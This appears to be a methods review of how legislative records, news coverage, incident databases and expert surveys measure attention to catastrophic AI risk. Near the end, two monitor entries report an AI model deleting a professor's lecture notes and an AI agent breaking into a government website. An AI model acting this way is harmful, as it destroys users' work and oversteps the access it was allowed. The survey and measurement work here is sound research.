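| 117th (2021–22) | 19% | 28% | 25% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 25% | 27% | 15% | 33% |
| 119th (from 2025) | 15% | 37% | 10% | 38% |

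Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group in the current Congress, but "other", which includes civil society and non-profit organisations, is slightly larger. The share of academics has fallen, as Dye's work on expert witnesses would lead us to expect when an issue becomes established. The share of government witnesses has also fallen, although Dye found that agencies usually gain ground at that stage. This may be because companies hold much of the technical knowledge about AI, which Stanford HAI suggests makes them both more useful to committees and keener to be heard. The early percentages are based on few witnesses, so the differences between the first two or three Congresses may not mean much.

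The team also sorted the witnesses into twelve subject areas. General AI governance had the most, with 113, followed by national security and defence with 74. The others were finance and economic policy, research and innovation, government modernisation, user risks and rights, privacy and legal matters, education and the workforce, health, industry and commerce, transport, and energy. There was no separate category for catastrophic risk. A hearing on loss of control would probably go under general governance, and one on weapons made with AI's help under national security. These two areas account for 44 per cent of all appearances, but they may also include hearings on procurement, standards and competition with China, so the published figures cannot be used to estimate how much attention catastrophic risk received.

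A hearing's subject may also be a poor guide to what people said. A member can ask about extinction at a hearing on AI in banking, and witnesses at a hearing on AI governance can spend the whole time on copyright. A search by title misses hearings on other subjects where AI came up for half an hour. Measuring how much time went to catastrophic risk requires the transcripts.

Committee reports, which explain a bill or set out the results of an investigation, are a separate record. The AI Index team searched them on the website of Congress for "artificial intelligence" and, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 report, found 136 mentions in the 118th Congress, 84 per cent more than in the previous one. The appropriations committees of both chambers, which decide on federal spending, mentioned AI most often between 2001 and 2023. Sentences in spending reports that encourage an agency to train its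 staff in AI are useful evidence of how widely the technology has spread through government, but they take almost no effort to add and seldom concern danger.

### Questions to ministers

In parliamentary systems, members can put questions to ministers, who normally have to answer. Time in the chamber limits the number of oral questions, but written questions are much less constrained, and one determined member can submit dozens in a month. A count of written questions on AI risk may therefore reflect the efforts of a few members, or of a campaign that gave them the text. The number of different members who asked is a better measure, preferably as a share of all members who submitted questions in the period.

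Questions are easier to classify than speeches because they are short and usually about one thing. A coder can decide fairly easily whether "What assessment has the department made of the risk of losing control of advanced AI systems?" concerns catastrophic risk. The answers are also useful because they put the government's position on the record, and later answers can show whether it has changed. But a minister's office can reuse a standard reply indefinitely, so a long series of answers does not necessarily mean that anyone in the department has thought about the problem again.

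The US Congress has no equivalent of parliamentary questions. Members write to agencies and companies, and can send witnesses further questions after a hearing, but these letters are scattered over many websites and hard to count completely. Counting questions is therefore of little use for comparing Congress with a parliament such as Britain's.

### Bills

Introducing a bill takes more work than asking a question, though not necessarily much more. In the United States, any member of Congress can introduce one, and most bills go no further. Stanford HAI's 2025 report counted 221 AI-related federal bills proposed in 2024, of which 4 passed. Its 2024 report counted 88 proposed in 2022. The two reports again give different counts for 2023, with 181 in the earlier report and 171 in the later one.

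The rise from 88 to 221 bills shows that more members wanted to be associated with AI legislation, or that the same members introduced more of it. It doesn't show that Congress as a whole spent more time on the subject, since a bill that no committee takes up uses none of the institution's time. To measure attention, an analyst could count only the bills that received a hearing or a vote. The other bills still show what worries their sponsors. Sponsors have to specify what a bill would prohibit, require or fund, so it is harder to be vague in a bill than in a speech.

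Bill counts also need a denominator that accounts for the legislative calendar. In Congress, a bill stays alive for the whole two-year term, so a member who introduced one in the first year has no reason to introduce it again in the second. Comparing complete terms avoids this problem but gives only one data point every two years.

### Laws

Passing a law takes a lot of work, so each law is evidence that its issue reached the agenda. But a legislature may consider an issue closely and decide not to act, so counting laws can miss attention. The AI Index reports also show how much the count depends on the definition of "AI-related".

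For its 2024 report, Stanford HAI searched laws from 128 countries for "artificial intelligence" and found 28 passed in 2023 that used the phrase. Two people rated how relevant each law was to AI. They rated 2 as highly relevant and 18 as moderately relevant, and the other 8 mentioned AI only in passing. An American spending law from an earlier year fell into this last group because it encouraged agencies to consider training workers for fields that included AI. For the 2025 report, the team searched laws from 116 countries and territories and found 30 for 2023, 40 for 2024 and 204 since 2016.

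Stanford HAI changed the method completely for the 2026 report. It worked with Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation, and covered only the G20 countries. A browser agent run by a language model searched the legislative websites, using several keywords in each country's language. Google's Gemini model classified each document as relevant legislation or not. A second pass recorded details such as the sectors affected and the law's objectives, and a third extracted the supporting passages. The AI Index team then checked every law on the list by hand.

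This method found 11 laws in 2025. The totals by country show why that figure can't be added to the earlier series. The United States had 27 laws for 2016 to 2024 under the old method and 25 for 2016 to 2025 under the new one. Russia's total fell from 20 to 5. The new totals cover an extra year but are lower, so the difference must come from the definition. The new count is probably closer to the number of laws that are mainly about AI. The two series overlap from 2016 to 2024, but they cover different sets of countries, so their yearly totals can't be compared directly. Stanford HAI warns that the numbers may differ from the previous year's, that a large law with several AI provisions counts once, and that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

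American states have been much more active than Congress. The 2025 report gives 49 state laws related to AI in 2023 and 131 in 2024, and the 2026 report gives 150 in 2025. The 2024 report had given only 38 for 2023. The count for that year rose at least partly because the team added laws listed by a commercial tracker, MultiState, even when they did not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The 2026 report is inconsistent about whether this rule still applied. A footnote limits the count to laws containing the phrase, but the appendix describes adding the tracker's laws as before.

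Very few of these laws concern catastrophic risk. The examples Stanford HAI describes from 2024 include an Alabama law against deceptive election media and a Massachusetts law that spends $1.26 billion on information technology, $25 million of it on AI. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required safety tests of the most advanced models before release. The legislature had debated and passed the bill, but it was not counted because it never became law. A year later, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. The 2026 report counts SB 53 as one of 150 laws, with the same weight as a law on chatbot disclosures.

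The 2025 report also compares mentions of AI in each legislature with the number of AI laws passed, and finds that countries with more mentions generally have more laws. Belgium, Portugal and Russia are exceptions. Portugal and Russia each had 20 laws, more than Spain, which had the most mentions of any country, so ranking countries by laws would give a different order from ranking them by mentions. The comparison doesn't establish that talking about AI leads to legislation, since larger or more transparent legislatures may have more of both on record.

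### Press releases and public statements

Press releases, interviews and social media posts by members of Congress are a weak measure of how much attention the institution gives to AI risk, because they take no time from other legislative business. They can, however, show how many members have noticed the issue. A hundred speeches by one senator and one speech each by a hundred senators would give the same count, but the second would matter far more for the prospects of legislation.

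One independent analyst tried to assess the views of every sitting member of Congress on AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model with access to web search, collected each member's public statements on the subject. GPT-4o then scored how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, how concerned they were about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. The project cost a few hundred dollars.

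About 20 members of Congress, or roughly 4 per cent, appeared to take AGI seriously. The model found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 members, more than a quarter. Taking AGI seriously was not associated with either party. Most members with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats, although the pattern across Congress was mostly noise. Members of both parties often talked about AI in terms of China, and the most conservative members were more likely to talk about it only in those terms.

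The figure of 20 is not a count of members worried about catastrophic risk, since the analyst describes seven of the 21 members listed as concerned mainly or only with losing a race to China. The threshold for inclusion also seems low in places. One representative is listed with a quotation that AI is likely to be among the most consequential technologies of the century, which many people would accept without believing in AGI. Another is listed because of a podcast appearance in 2023. But a member can take the risk seriously while thinking it unlikely. Representative Don Beyer, for example, has argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction would deserve attention.

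The analyst acknowledged that summarising people's beliefs is subjective, that politicians change their minds, and that an AI model wrote much of the code. The analyst checked many of the quotations and found that the model had made at least one mistake. The scores looked reasonable in spot checks, but they are noisy. Moderates appeared to worry less than members at either extreme, but this pattern rests on too few people to be reliable.

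No human coders independently scored a sample of members, so the survey's error rates are unknown. A member with no quotations may have said nothing, or the search may have missed their statements, which is probably more common for members who get little press coverage. A remark from 2023 also counts as much as one made a month before the survey, so the results show who had ever spoken about the subject rather than how much attention it was getting at a particular time. Repeating the survey and counting only statements from a fixed period, such as the previous six months, would produce a useful series. The existing survey predates the September 2026 warnings by AI company staff, so it could serve as a rough baseline for measuring attention after them, provided that the same models and instructions score both periods.

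### When AI writes the text

Language models have made most of these records faster to produce, including speeches, press releases, written questions and letters to agencies. An aide who once needed a day to learn enough about AI for a short speech can now get a competent draft in a minute. A mention in 2026 may therefore represent less effort, and less thought by the member, than a mention in 2016. This makes long-term comparisons, such as the AI Index's ninefold rise in mentions since 2016, less reliable even where the counting rule stays the same.

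A chamber has limited hours, so the total amount of speaking would hardly change even if language models wrote every speech. But members of the US House of Representatives can also place written remarks in the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings, without delivering them. The length of that material is limited mainly by the effort of writing it. An analyst should separate spoken from inserted text, which the Record's layout allows, and be suspicious of a rise that appears only in the inserted text.

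Using shares instead of counts removes some of the problem. If offices produce twice as much text on every subject, AI's share stays the same. The share would still rise if staff used language models mostly for technical subjects they knew little about, including AI. Models also overuse certain phrases, and a draft on almost any industry may now include a sentence about the risks and opportunities of AI. Such sentences would pass a keyword filter, though a good codebook would exclude them as too slight.

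Proving that a model wrote a particular speech is hard, but across thousands of speeches, researchers can check whether words that models use unusually often became more frequent after chatbots became widely available in late 2022. If these words became more common in speeches on AI but not in others, the rise in the number of speeches on AI will overstate the rise in members' attention.

### The best record for catastrophic risk

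For the US Congress, the best single measure is probably the share of words in committee hearings that concern catastrophic AI risk. Hearing time is scarce, so a chair has to choose AI over other subjects, and witnesses and members have to speak in person. The transcripts also show whether a hearing on "AI governance" dealt with loss of control or with copyright, which a researcher can't tell from its title or witness list.

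If a hearing has about 20,000 words, the 107 hearings in the AI Index data contain slightly over two million, which a language model can classify cheaply. The analyst should also search the transcripts of all other hearings for mentions of AI, classify the passages found, and divide the resulting word count by the total for all hearings. Some official transcripts appear months late, so the most recent figures will need revision.

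In a parliament like the British one, debates in the chamber deserve as much weight as committee sessions. A member who wants a whole debate on AI has to compete for time with members who want other subjects debated, and committees also have to choose which subjects to schedule. For both debates and committees, attention can be measured by dividing the words spoken on catastrophic risk by all words spoken, which makes the two kinds of legislature roughly comparable.

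Attention measured from hearings depends on the chair, who controls the schedule, and more careful coding can't correct for this. A subject that many members care about may get no hearing, while one enthusiastic chair can hold several. There are also only about a dozen AI hearings a year on average, so one long session on loss of control could double the annual figure. The number of different members who raised catastrophic risk in speech during the year is therefore worth reporting alongside the share of words. If the share of words rises while the number of members stays at five or six, the most likely explanation is that the same few people got more time.

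## Counting attention in the news

Nobody publishes a complete record of the news comparable to a legislature's official record of its debates, so researchers have to assemble their own from databases. Their choice of database affects which outlets they count and whether they can calculate AI risk's share of all coverage.

GDELT is a free project that monitors online news around the world. A search returns links to articles and basic details about them, but not their text. Media Cloud, an open-source project, also collects online news and keeps lists of outlets by country, which makes it easier to say what a count represents. LexisNexis and Factiva are commercial archives with the full text of many newspapers, including articles behind paywalls. Their contents depend on contracts with publishers, so an outlet can disappear partway through a time series.

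A newspaper's own archive is the most complete source, but only for that newspaper. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* used the *Wall Street Journal*'s archive, which holds 387,051 articles published from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 7,787 contained both an AI term and a risk term. Such articles rose from 0.31 per cent of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025. As with any keyword list, some matching articles will not be about AI risk.

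The same study used a topic model, a statistical method that finds recurring themes, to sort the articles by type of risk. The series labelled "misinformation" peaked mainly when the newspaper covered AI laws and policy, such as the European Union's AI Act. The model produced no series for the safety of AI systems, the category that would include loss of control. Topic models tend to miss rare subjects, so they are a poor way to measure attention to catastrophic risk.

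### Outlets, copies and prominence

A raw search of online news mixes national newspapers with company blogs and press-release sites, so researchers need a list of outlets to include. For comparisons over time, the list should stay the same. Otherwise, when a database adds a thousand websites, interest in every topic will appear to surge.

Many articles are copies. Hundreds of websites may carry the same news agency story, and local newspapers with the same owner often share articles. Software can find copies by looking for long runs of identical words. Whether to remove them depends on what the researcher is measuring. To find out how many stories journalists produced, a researcher should count each story once. To measure AI's share of news space, the researcher should keep the copies, because each outlet used space on them. Either way, the same rule has to apply to AI stories and to the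 total, because removing copies only from the AI stories would make the share too low.

Prominence is harder to measure. Print archives often record the page on which an article appeared, but researchers can't tell from a keyword search of the web whether a story led the home page for a day or never appeared there. They can weight articles by length or by the size of the outlet's audience, though both are rough substitutes for knowing an article's placement.

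Researchers who count news articles about AI can at least exclude those that barely mention it. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched Factiva for articles on AI in 12 English-language outlets from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They got 48,201 results for January 2022 to September 2024, some of which were about Air India rather than artificial intelligence. They then tested four filters on 100 hand-labelled articles. The best one used a language model to name an article's three central topics and kept the article if AI was among them. Fewer than one in five of the results (8,924 articles) passed this filter.

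### Which AI risks the news covers

Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos have made two of the most detailed studies of AI risks in the news. One, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, covers 27 countries. The other, in which Allaham and colleagues used keywords from news articles and incident reports, covers six. Both used GDELT to find English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, so their samples probably overlap heavily. Most of the articles GDELT found did not make it into the analysis:

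| Articles remaining | 27-country study | Six-country study |
|---|---|---|
| Links found through GDELT | 1,218,058 | 921,057 |
| From outlets on a Media Cloud list | 235,636 | 178,172 |
| From outlets with a usable rating of political leaning | 163,314 | Not a condition |
| Full text obtained | 42,853 | 31,252 |
| Reporting a negative impact of AI | 16,312 | 12,385 |

The researchers could not download the text of about three-quarters of the remaining articles in the 27-country study and more than four-fifths in the six-country study, many because they were behind paywalls or no longer online. The results therefore describe free news sites better than they describe the press as a whole. In the six-country study, *Forbes* supplied 836 articles and the *New York Times* 366.

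GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, did most of the classification. It picked out articles that described an effect of AI, summarised each negative effect in a sentence, and assigned each summary to a category. For the 27-country study, two of the researchers first coded 1,060 summaries by hand. They started with a list of risks drawn from government and company policies and added 16 categories for harms not on the list, including existential risk.

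GPT-4o's average F1 on these categories was a mediocre 0.60, so the researchers reported only the six broad categories in which its recall was at least 0.70. Of the articles reporting a negative impact, 50.6 per cent mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 per cent mentioned legal and rights-related risks. Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI, appeared in 14.2 per cent, content safety risks in 8.3 per cent, existential risks in 7.2 per cent and environmental risks in 1.9 per cent. This ranking leaves out system and operational failures, the third most common kind of risk in the hand-coded sample.

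The 7.2 per cent amounts to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 per cent of the AI-related articles whose text Allaham and colleagues obtained. The share of all news would be much smaller, but it can't be calculated from the study, which collected only articles matching AI keywords. GPT-4o also applied the existential label too often, to about 48 of the hand-coded summaries when the coders had found 38. If it overcounted articles to the same degree, the 7.2 per cent should be closer to 6. On the other hand, the study put AI's help with chemical and biological weapons under content safety, so the existential category misses some catastrophic AI risk.

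The instructions printed in the appendix define existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, focusing on fairness and accountability. This definition is presumably a copying error, since it almost exactly matches the one for another category, ethical impact. GPT-4o still identified about 36 of the 38 existential risks. Either it received different instructions from the printed ones, or it relied on the label's name instead of the definition, a tendency that Halterman and Keith found in other models.

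Existential risk received the most coverage in Europe and the Middle East, where it appeared in 9.0 per cent of articles reporting negative impacts, compared with 6.7 per cent in North America. The share was lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones, at 9.1 per cent compared with 6.8 per cent. In Oceania the figure for right-leaning outlets was 23.1 per cent, but the sample included very few of them.

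The six-country study used the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that combines many existing lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, with an average F1 of 0.90 on 300 hand-coded summaries. The table gives the percentage of each country's risk articles that mentioned each category. An article could mention more than one category.

| Category | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
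|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| System safety and failures | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
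| Human–computer interaction | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The differences between countries were statistically significant for every category except privacy and security, but they may be weak evidence about the countries themselves. The *Jerusalem Post* supplied 190 of the 266 Israeli articles, and the *Daily Maverick* 148 of the 206 South African ones, so the last two columns mostly reflect one newspaper each. The study counts existential risk under system safety and gives no separate figure for it.

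Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Misuse appeared in 43.1 per cent of the risk articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2 per cent of those from left-leaning ones. For discrimination, the figures were 36.1 and 24.9 per cent. Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets often reported on different harms within the same category, so two outlets can have the same score in a category while covering different risks. Under discrimination, right-leaning outlets complained of AI systems biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour. Under system safety, right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, and left-leaning outlets about unreliable chatbots.

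The groups of outlets are also rather odd. About a quarter of the articles in the right-leaning group came from NewsBusters, a site devoted to criticising liberal bias in the media, which may explain much of that group's interest in biased AI. About a third of those in the "least biased" American group came from Singapore's Channel NewsAsia and Britain's *The Economist*.

### Company announcements and talk of doom

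People who study news about AI often complain that it follows the industry's lead, while people in the industry often complain that it is obsessed with killer robots. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, by Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, compares these complaints with the research. It cites a 2018 study of British news, led by J. Scott Brennen, which found that nearly 60 per cent of articles on AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. Researchers in Canada found few critical voices in the established media, and a review of 30 studies found that most reported largely positive coverage with an emphasis on economics.

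Nielsen also cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented journalism that puts extinction claims ahead of present problems such as discrimination. Whether such articles dominate depends on their share of the coverage, which the 27-country study suggests is about 3 per cent of AI-related articles. They would be a small minority even if GPT-4o had missed half of them.

The tone of coverage is also relevant, though less directly. Piper and Pearman estimated that an article about AI in a North American outlet had a 33 per cent chance of being negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions. But the chance was 41 per cent for articles from the same North American outlets that turned up in the search without being mainly about AI. Those articles were not a random sample of other news, but the comparison suggests that the negativity has more to do with North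 American journalism in general than with AI. North American articles on AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary message, a gap that shrank to 5 points after the researchers adjusted for tone. Negative articles are often not about catastrophe, and in North America the negativity was concentrated in stories about politics, law, media and entertainment.

The two complaints are compatible because one is about what prompts an article and the other is about its subject. When a chief executive launches a model and warns of extinction in the same interview, the story supports both. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to take one set of articles and record what prompted each article, its sources and the risks it discusses.

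The evidence that industry prompts much of the coverage is fairly good but old. Brennen's figures predate ChatGPT, and Nielsen notes that later British headlines alternate between promises of solutions and warnings of imminent danger. Doom probably did not dominate coverage by volume up to October 2024. None of these studies measured prominence, so it could still have dominated front pages or the stories people remember. None of them covers the period after the warnings by AI company staff in September 2026.

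*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage. They found that both concern about losing control of AI and hope for its benefits in areas such as health care had grown.

### More stories about harm, but a smaller share

*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, monitors the news each day for stories about harm from AI. The company Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into events. About 1,000 of these events each day involve AI. Language models sort them into incidents (in which AI led to actual harm), hazards (in which it plausibly could), and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual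 articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles.

Counting events instead of articles keeps copies from inflating the total, since a hundred versions of one story count as one event. But it ignores prominence, so a story that ran on three websites counts as much as one that led every newspaper in the country.

The number of entries has grown quickly. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, an article on Stanford HAI's 2026 report, gives a peak of 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026. Yet the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* noted in November 2026 that incidents had gone down as a share of all AI news. The two trends are easy to reconcile, as these invented figures show:

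| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All news stories | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stories about AI | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Stories about harm from AI | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Harm stories as a share of AI news | 5% | 4% |
| Harm stories as a share of all news | 0.10% | 0.16% |

The number of harm stories rises by 60 per cent, but AI news as a whole doubles, so their share of it falls. Their share of all news still rises, because it depends on both changes:

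harm's share of all news = harm's share of AI news × AI's share of all news

Someone could cite the fall from 5 to 4 per cent as evidence that the media are losing interest in AI's dangers, or either of the other two trends as evidence that interest is growing. The share of all news is the right measure of attention, because AI risk competes for space with wars and elections as well as with other AI stories. The share of AI news measures how journalists portray AI, and it can fall simply because companies release more products, with no change in how journalists treat harm.

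The OECD's share is uncertain because its methodology page gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards, around 10 a day and an average of 30 a day, which would be 1 or 3 per cent of AI events. The OECD also replaced its classification method in November 2024 and has been recoding older entries, so comparisons across that date are reliable only for the years it has finished recoding.

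*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper from February 2026, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The share of coverage grew for some themes, rose and fell for some, and declined for others. A theme's share can decline while the number of stories about it holds steady or grows.

The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection compiled largely from news articles, shows similar shifts. TIME reported that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while those involving people's interactions with chatbots rose. Reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Help Net Security reported that the database's total rose from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025.

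### Why incident counts don't measure harm

A harm enters a database of this kind only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and gets a journalist interested, and if the resulting article appears in a source the database covers. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may never learn that AI was involved. Each of these steps can become more or less likely while the amount of harm stays the same. After a widely reported scam, for example, editors may run stories about similar scams that they would have ignored a month earlier. A rise from 233 to 362 therefore does not show that harm increased by 55 per cent.

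The OECD acknowledges that its entries probably represent only a subset of all incidents and hazards. Company reports have gaps too. Jaworski and Sutton searched 9,821 British company reports and found passages labelled as reporting actual harm from AI in only seven. They attribute the low number to where incidents get reported, not to how rarely they happen.

Entries in the OECD monitor also count equally, whatever the scale of the event. In November 2026, one entry was about the AI model Claude deleting a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. Another was about a forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years. Adding up such entries gives the number of events that journalists found worth reporting, but it can't give the total in deaths or money that an estimate of the stakes requires.

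The monitor dates entries by when the news coverage appeared, which can be long after the harm. An entry from 9 November 2026 describes South Korean pupils who cheated in exams with AI glasses in 2023. Another, from the following day, covers Australia's plan for an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that the monitor is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. If politicians keep returning to one harm, it can produce several entries, so a rise in political attention can look like a rise in harm.

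The error is most serious when someone uses incident counts to judge whether coverage is proportionate, because both the incident counts and the coverage come from the news. A risk that journalists ignore will have few articles and few recorded incidents, so its coverage will look about right. Incident counts are also a poor measure of catastrophic AI risk, because a database of past harms would contain no cases of human extinction however likely extinction was. Warnings about extinction may appear as hazards, but their number depends on how often people issue them and journalists report them.

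The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulatory decisions and reports that anyone can submit. These would cover some harms that journalists miss, though courts and regulators also see only the cases that someone brings to them.

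## Putting a figure on the stakes

An AI catastrophe has never happened, so researchers cannot estimate its probability from past harms and have to ask people for their judgement. The answers range from under 0.01 per cent to about 50 per cent, depending on the question and who is answering.

### From a probability to expected deaths

To turn a probability into a quantity that can be compared with other risks, an analyst first has to fix the outcome. Forecasters have used "catastrophe" for the death of a tenth of humanity, but also for a financial loss of $100 billion. The analyst then chooses a period, because a 1 per cent chance by 2030 is a much more urgent danger than a 1 per cent chance by 2100, and a unit, such as deaths. The rest is multiplication and division:

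expected deaths per year = probability × deaths if it happens ÷ years in the period

About 8.2 billion people are alive. A 1 per cent chance of extinction over 75 years therefore amounts to 82 million expected deaths, or about 1.1 million a year.

| Chance of extinction over 75 years | Expected deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 11,000 |
| 1% | 82 million | 1.1 million |
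| 10% | 820 million | 11 million |

People who have studied the question give estimates at both ends of this table. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites estimates of below 0.01 per cent from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and about 10 per cent by 2100 from the philosopher Toby Ord. As of March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put AI's contribution at about 3 percentage points.

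The yearly figures are averages over possible futures. In any actual future, AI would cause no extinction deaths in almost every year, but might kill everyone in one. Spreading the deaths evenly assumes that the danger is the same every year, although it may be greatest soon after AI overtakes people and before anyone has learned to control it. The date also affects who would die. Extinction in 2030 would kill people alive today, many with decades ahead of them, while most victims of extinction in 2090 haven't been born yet. Whatever the date, a count of deaths leaves out the people who would never be born.

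### What AI researchers answer

Early surveys were small and mostly about timing. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, asking when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and what risks it would bring. AI Impacts, a research group, ran a larger survey in 2016 and, according to its *FAQ*, repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 round had about 700 participants from two academic venues. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 participants, all researchers who had published in six venues.

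The most quoted result from 2023 concerns the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent, from 1,321 responses. Using the mean instead of the median roughly triples the estimated stakes. If every respondent is equally likely to be right, the mean is the better input, because the high answers account for most of the expected deaths. But some people who answer 50 per cent probably mean that they have no idea, and their answers raise the mean as much as a carefully considered 50 per cent would. Reporters sometimes confuse the two figures. For example, IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* calls the 5 per cent a mean.

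Neither figure converts directly into deaths, because people could survive permanent disempowerment and the question sets no deadline. IFLScience reports that when AI Impacts asked about the next hundred years instead, the typical answer was again 5 per cent. Either respondents expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the period. Other changes in wording had more effect. The share of respondents who gave the outcome more than a 10 per cent chance ranged from 41.2 to 51.4 per cent, depending on the wording.

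The results depend even more on who answers. An audience at a Harvard event on AI and extinction gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. These people had chosen to attend, and the organisers had changed the wording, so the result doesn't show that concern has risen since 2023. Publishing on machine learning also doesn't make someone an expert on its dangers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Growiec and Prettner read Field's results as showing that this partly explains the disagreement. Those who know the concepts may be better informed, or they may have studied them because they were already worried.

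Two sources from November 2026 are weaker evidence about the size of the risk than their headlines suggest. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could favour that policy at a 1 per cent risk or a 30 per cent one, so the result doesn't show how large the researchers think the risk is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The models learned from text in which people discuss these estimates, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

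### Specialists and trained forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, compared forecasts from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert expected a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction from all causes by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

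Individual answers differed far more than the medians. The middle 90 per cent of the tournament's forecasts for extinction caused by AI before 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent, even excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero. Spread over 75 years, those probabilities imply from about 100 expected deaths a year to 40 million.

The institute later brought together 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Because of how the participants were chosen, the gap is weak evidence of how far specialists and forecasters differ in general.

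The newest comparable estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In May and June 2026, panellists gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030 (reported by the institute in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the median estimates from the panel and the tournament for the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years because of AI.

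| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A tenth of humanity is 820 million people, so the 10 per cent in the last row means at least 82 million expected deaths by 2100, the same as a 1 per cent chance of extinction. The number would be higher if such a catastrophe killed well over a tenth. In the same row, the risk grows by 0.2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 but by only 0.1 points a year after that. Spreading the risk evenly would give 1.1 million expected deaths a year throughout, about a third less than the 1.6 million that the forecasts imply for the two decades before 2050.

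The LEAP figures are conditional, so an analyst who wants a single number must decide how likely each scenario is. If rapid progress had a 25 per cent chance and slow progress were the only alternative, the risk by 2100 would be 4 per cent (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2). Panel results also need careful reading. The institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed that it had misreported a question asking panellists to predict other people's judgements.

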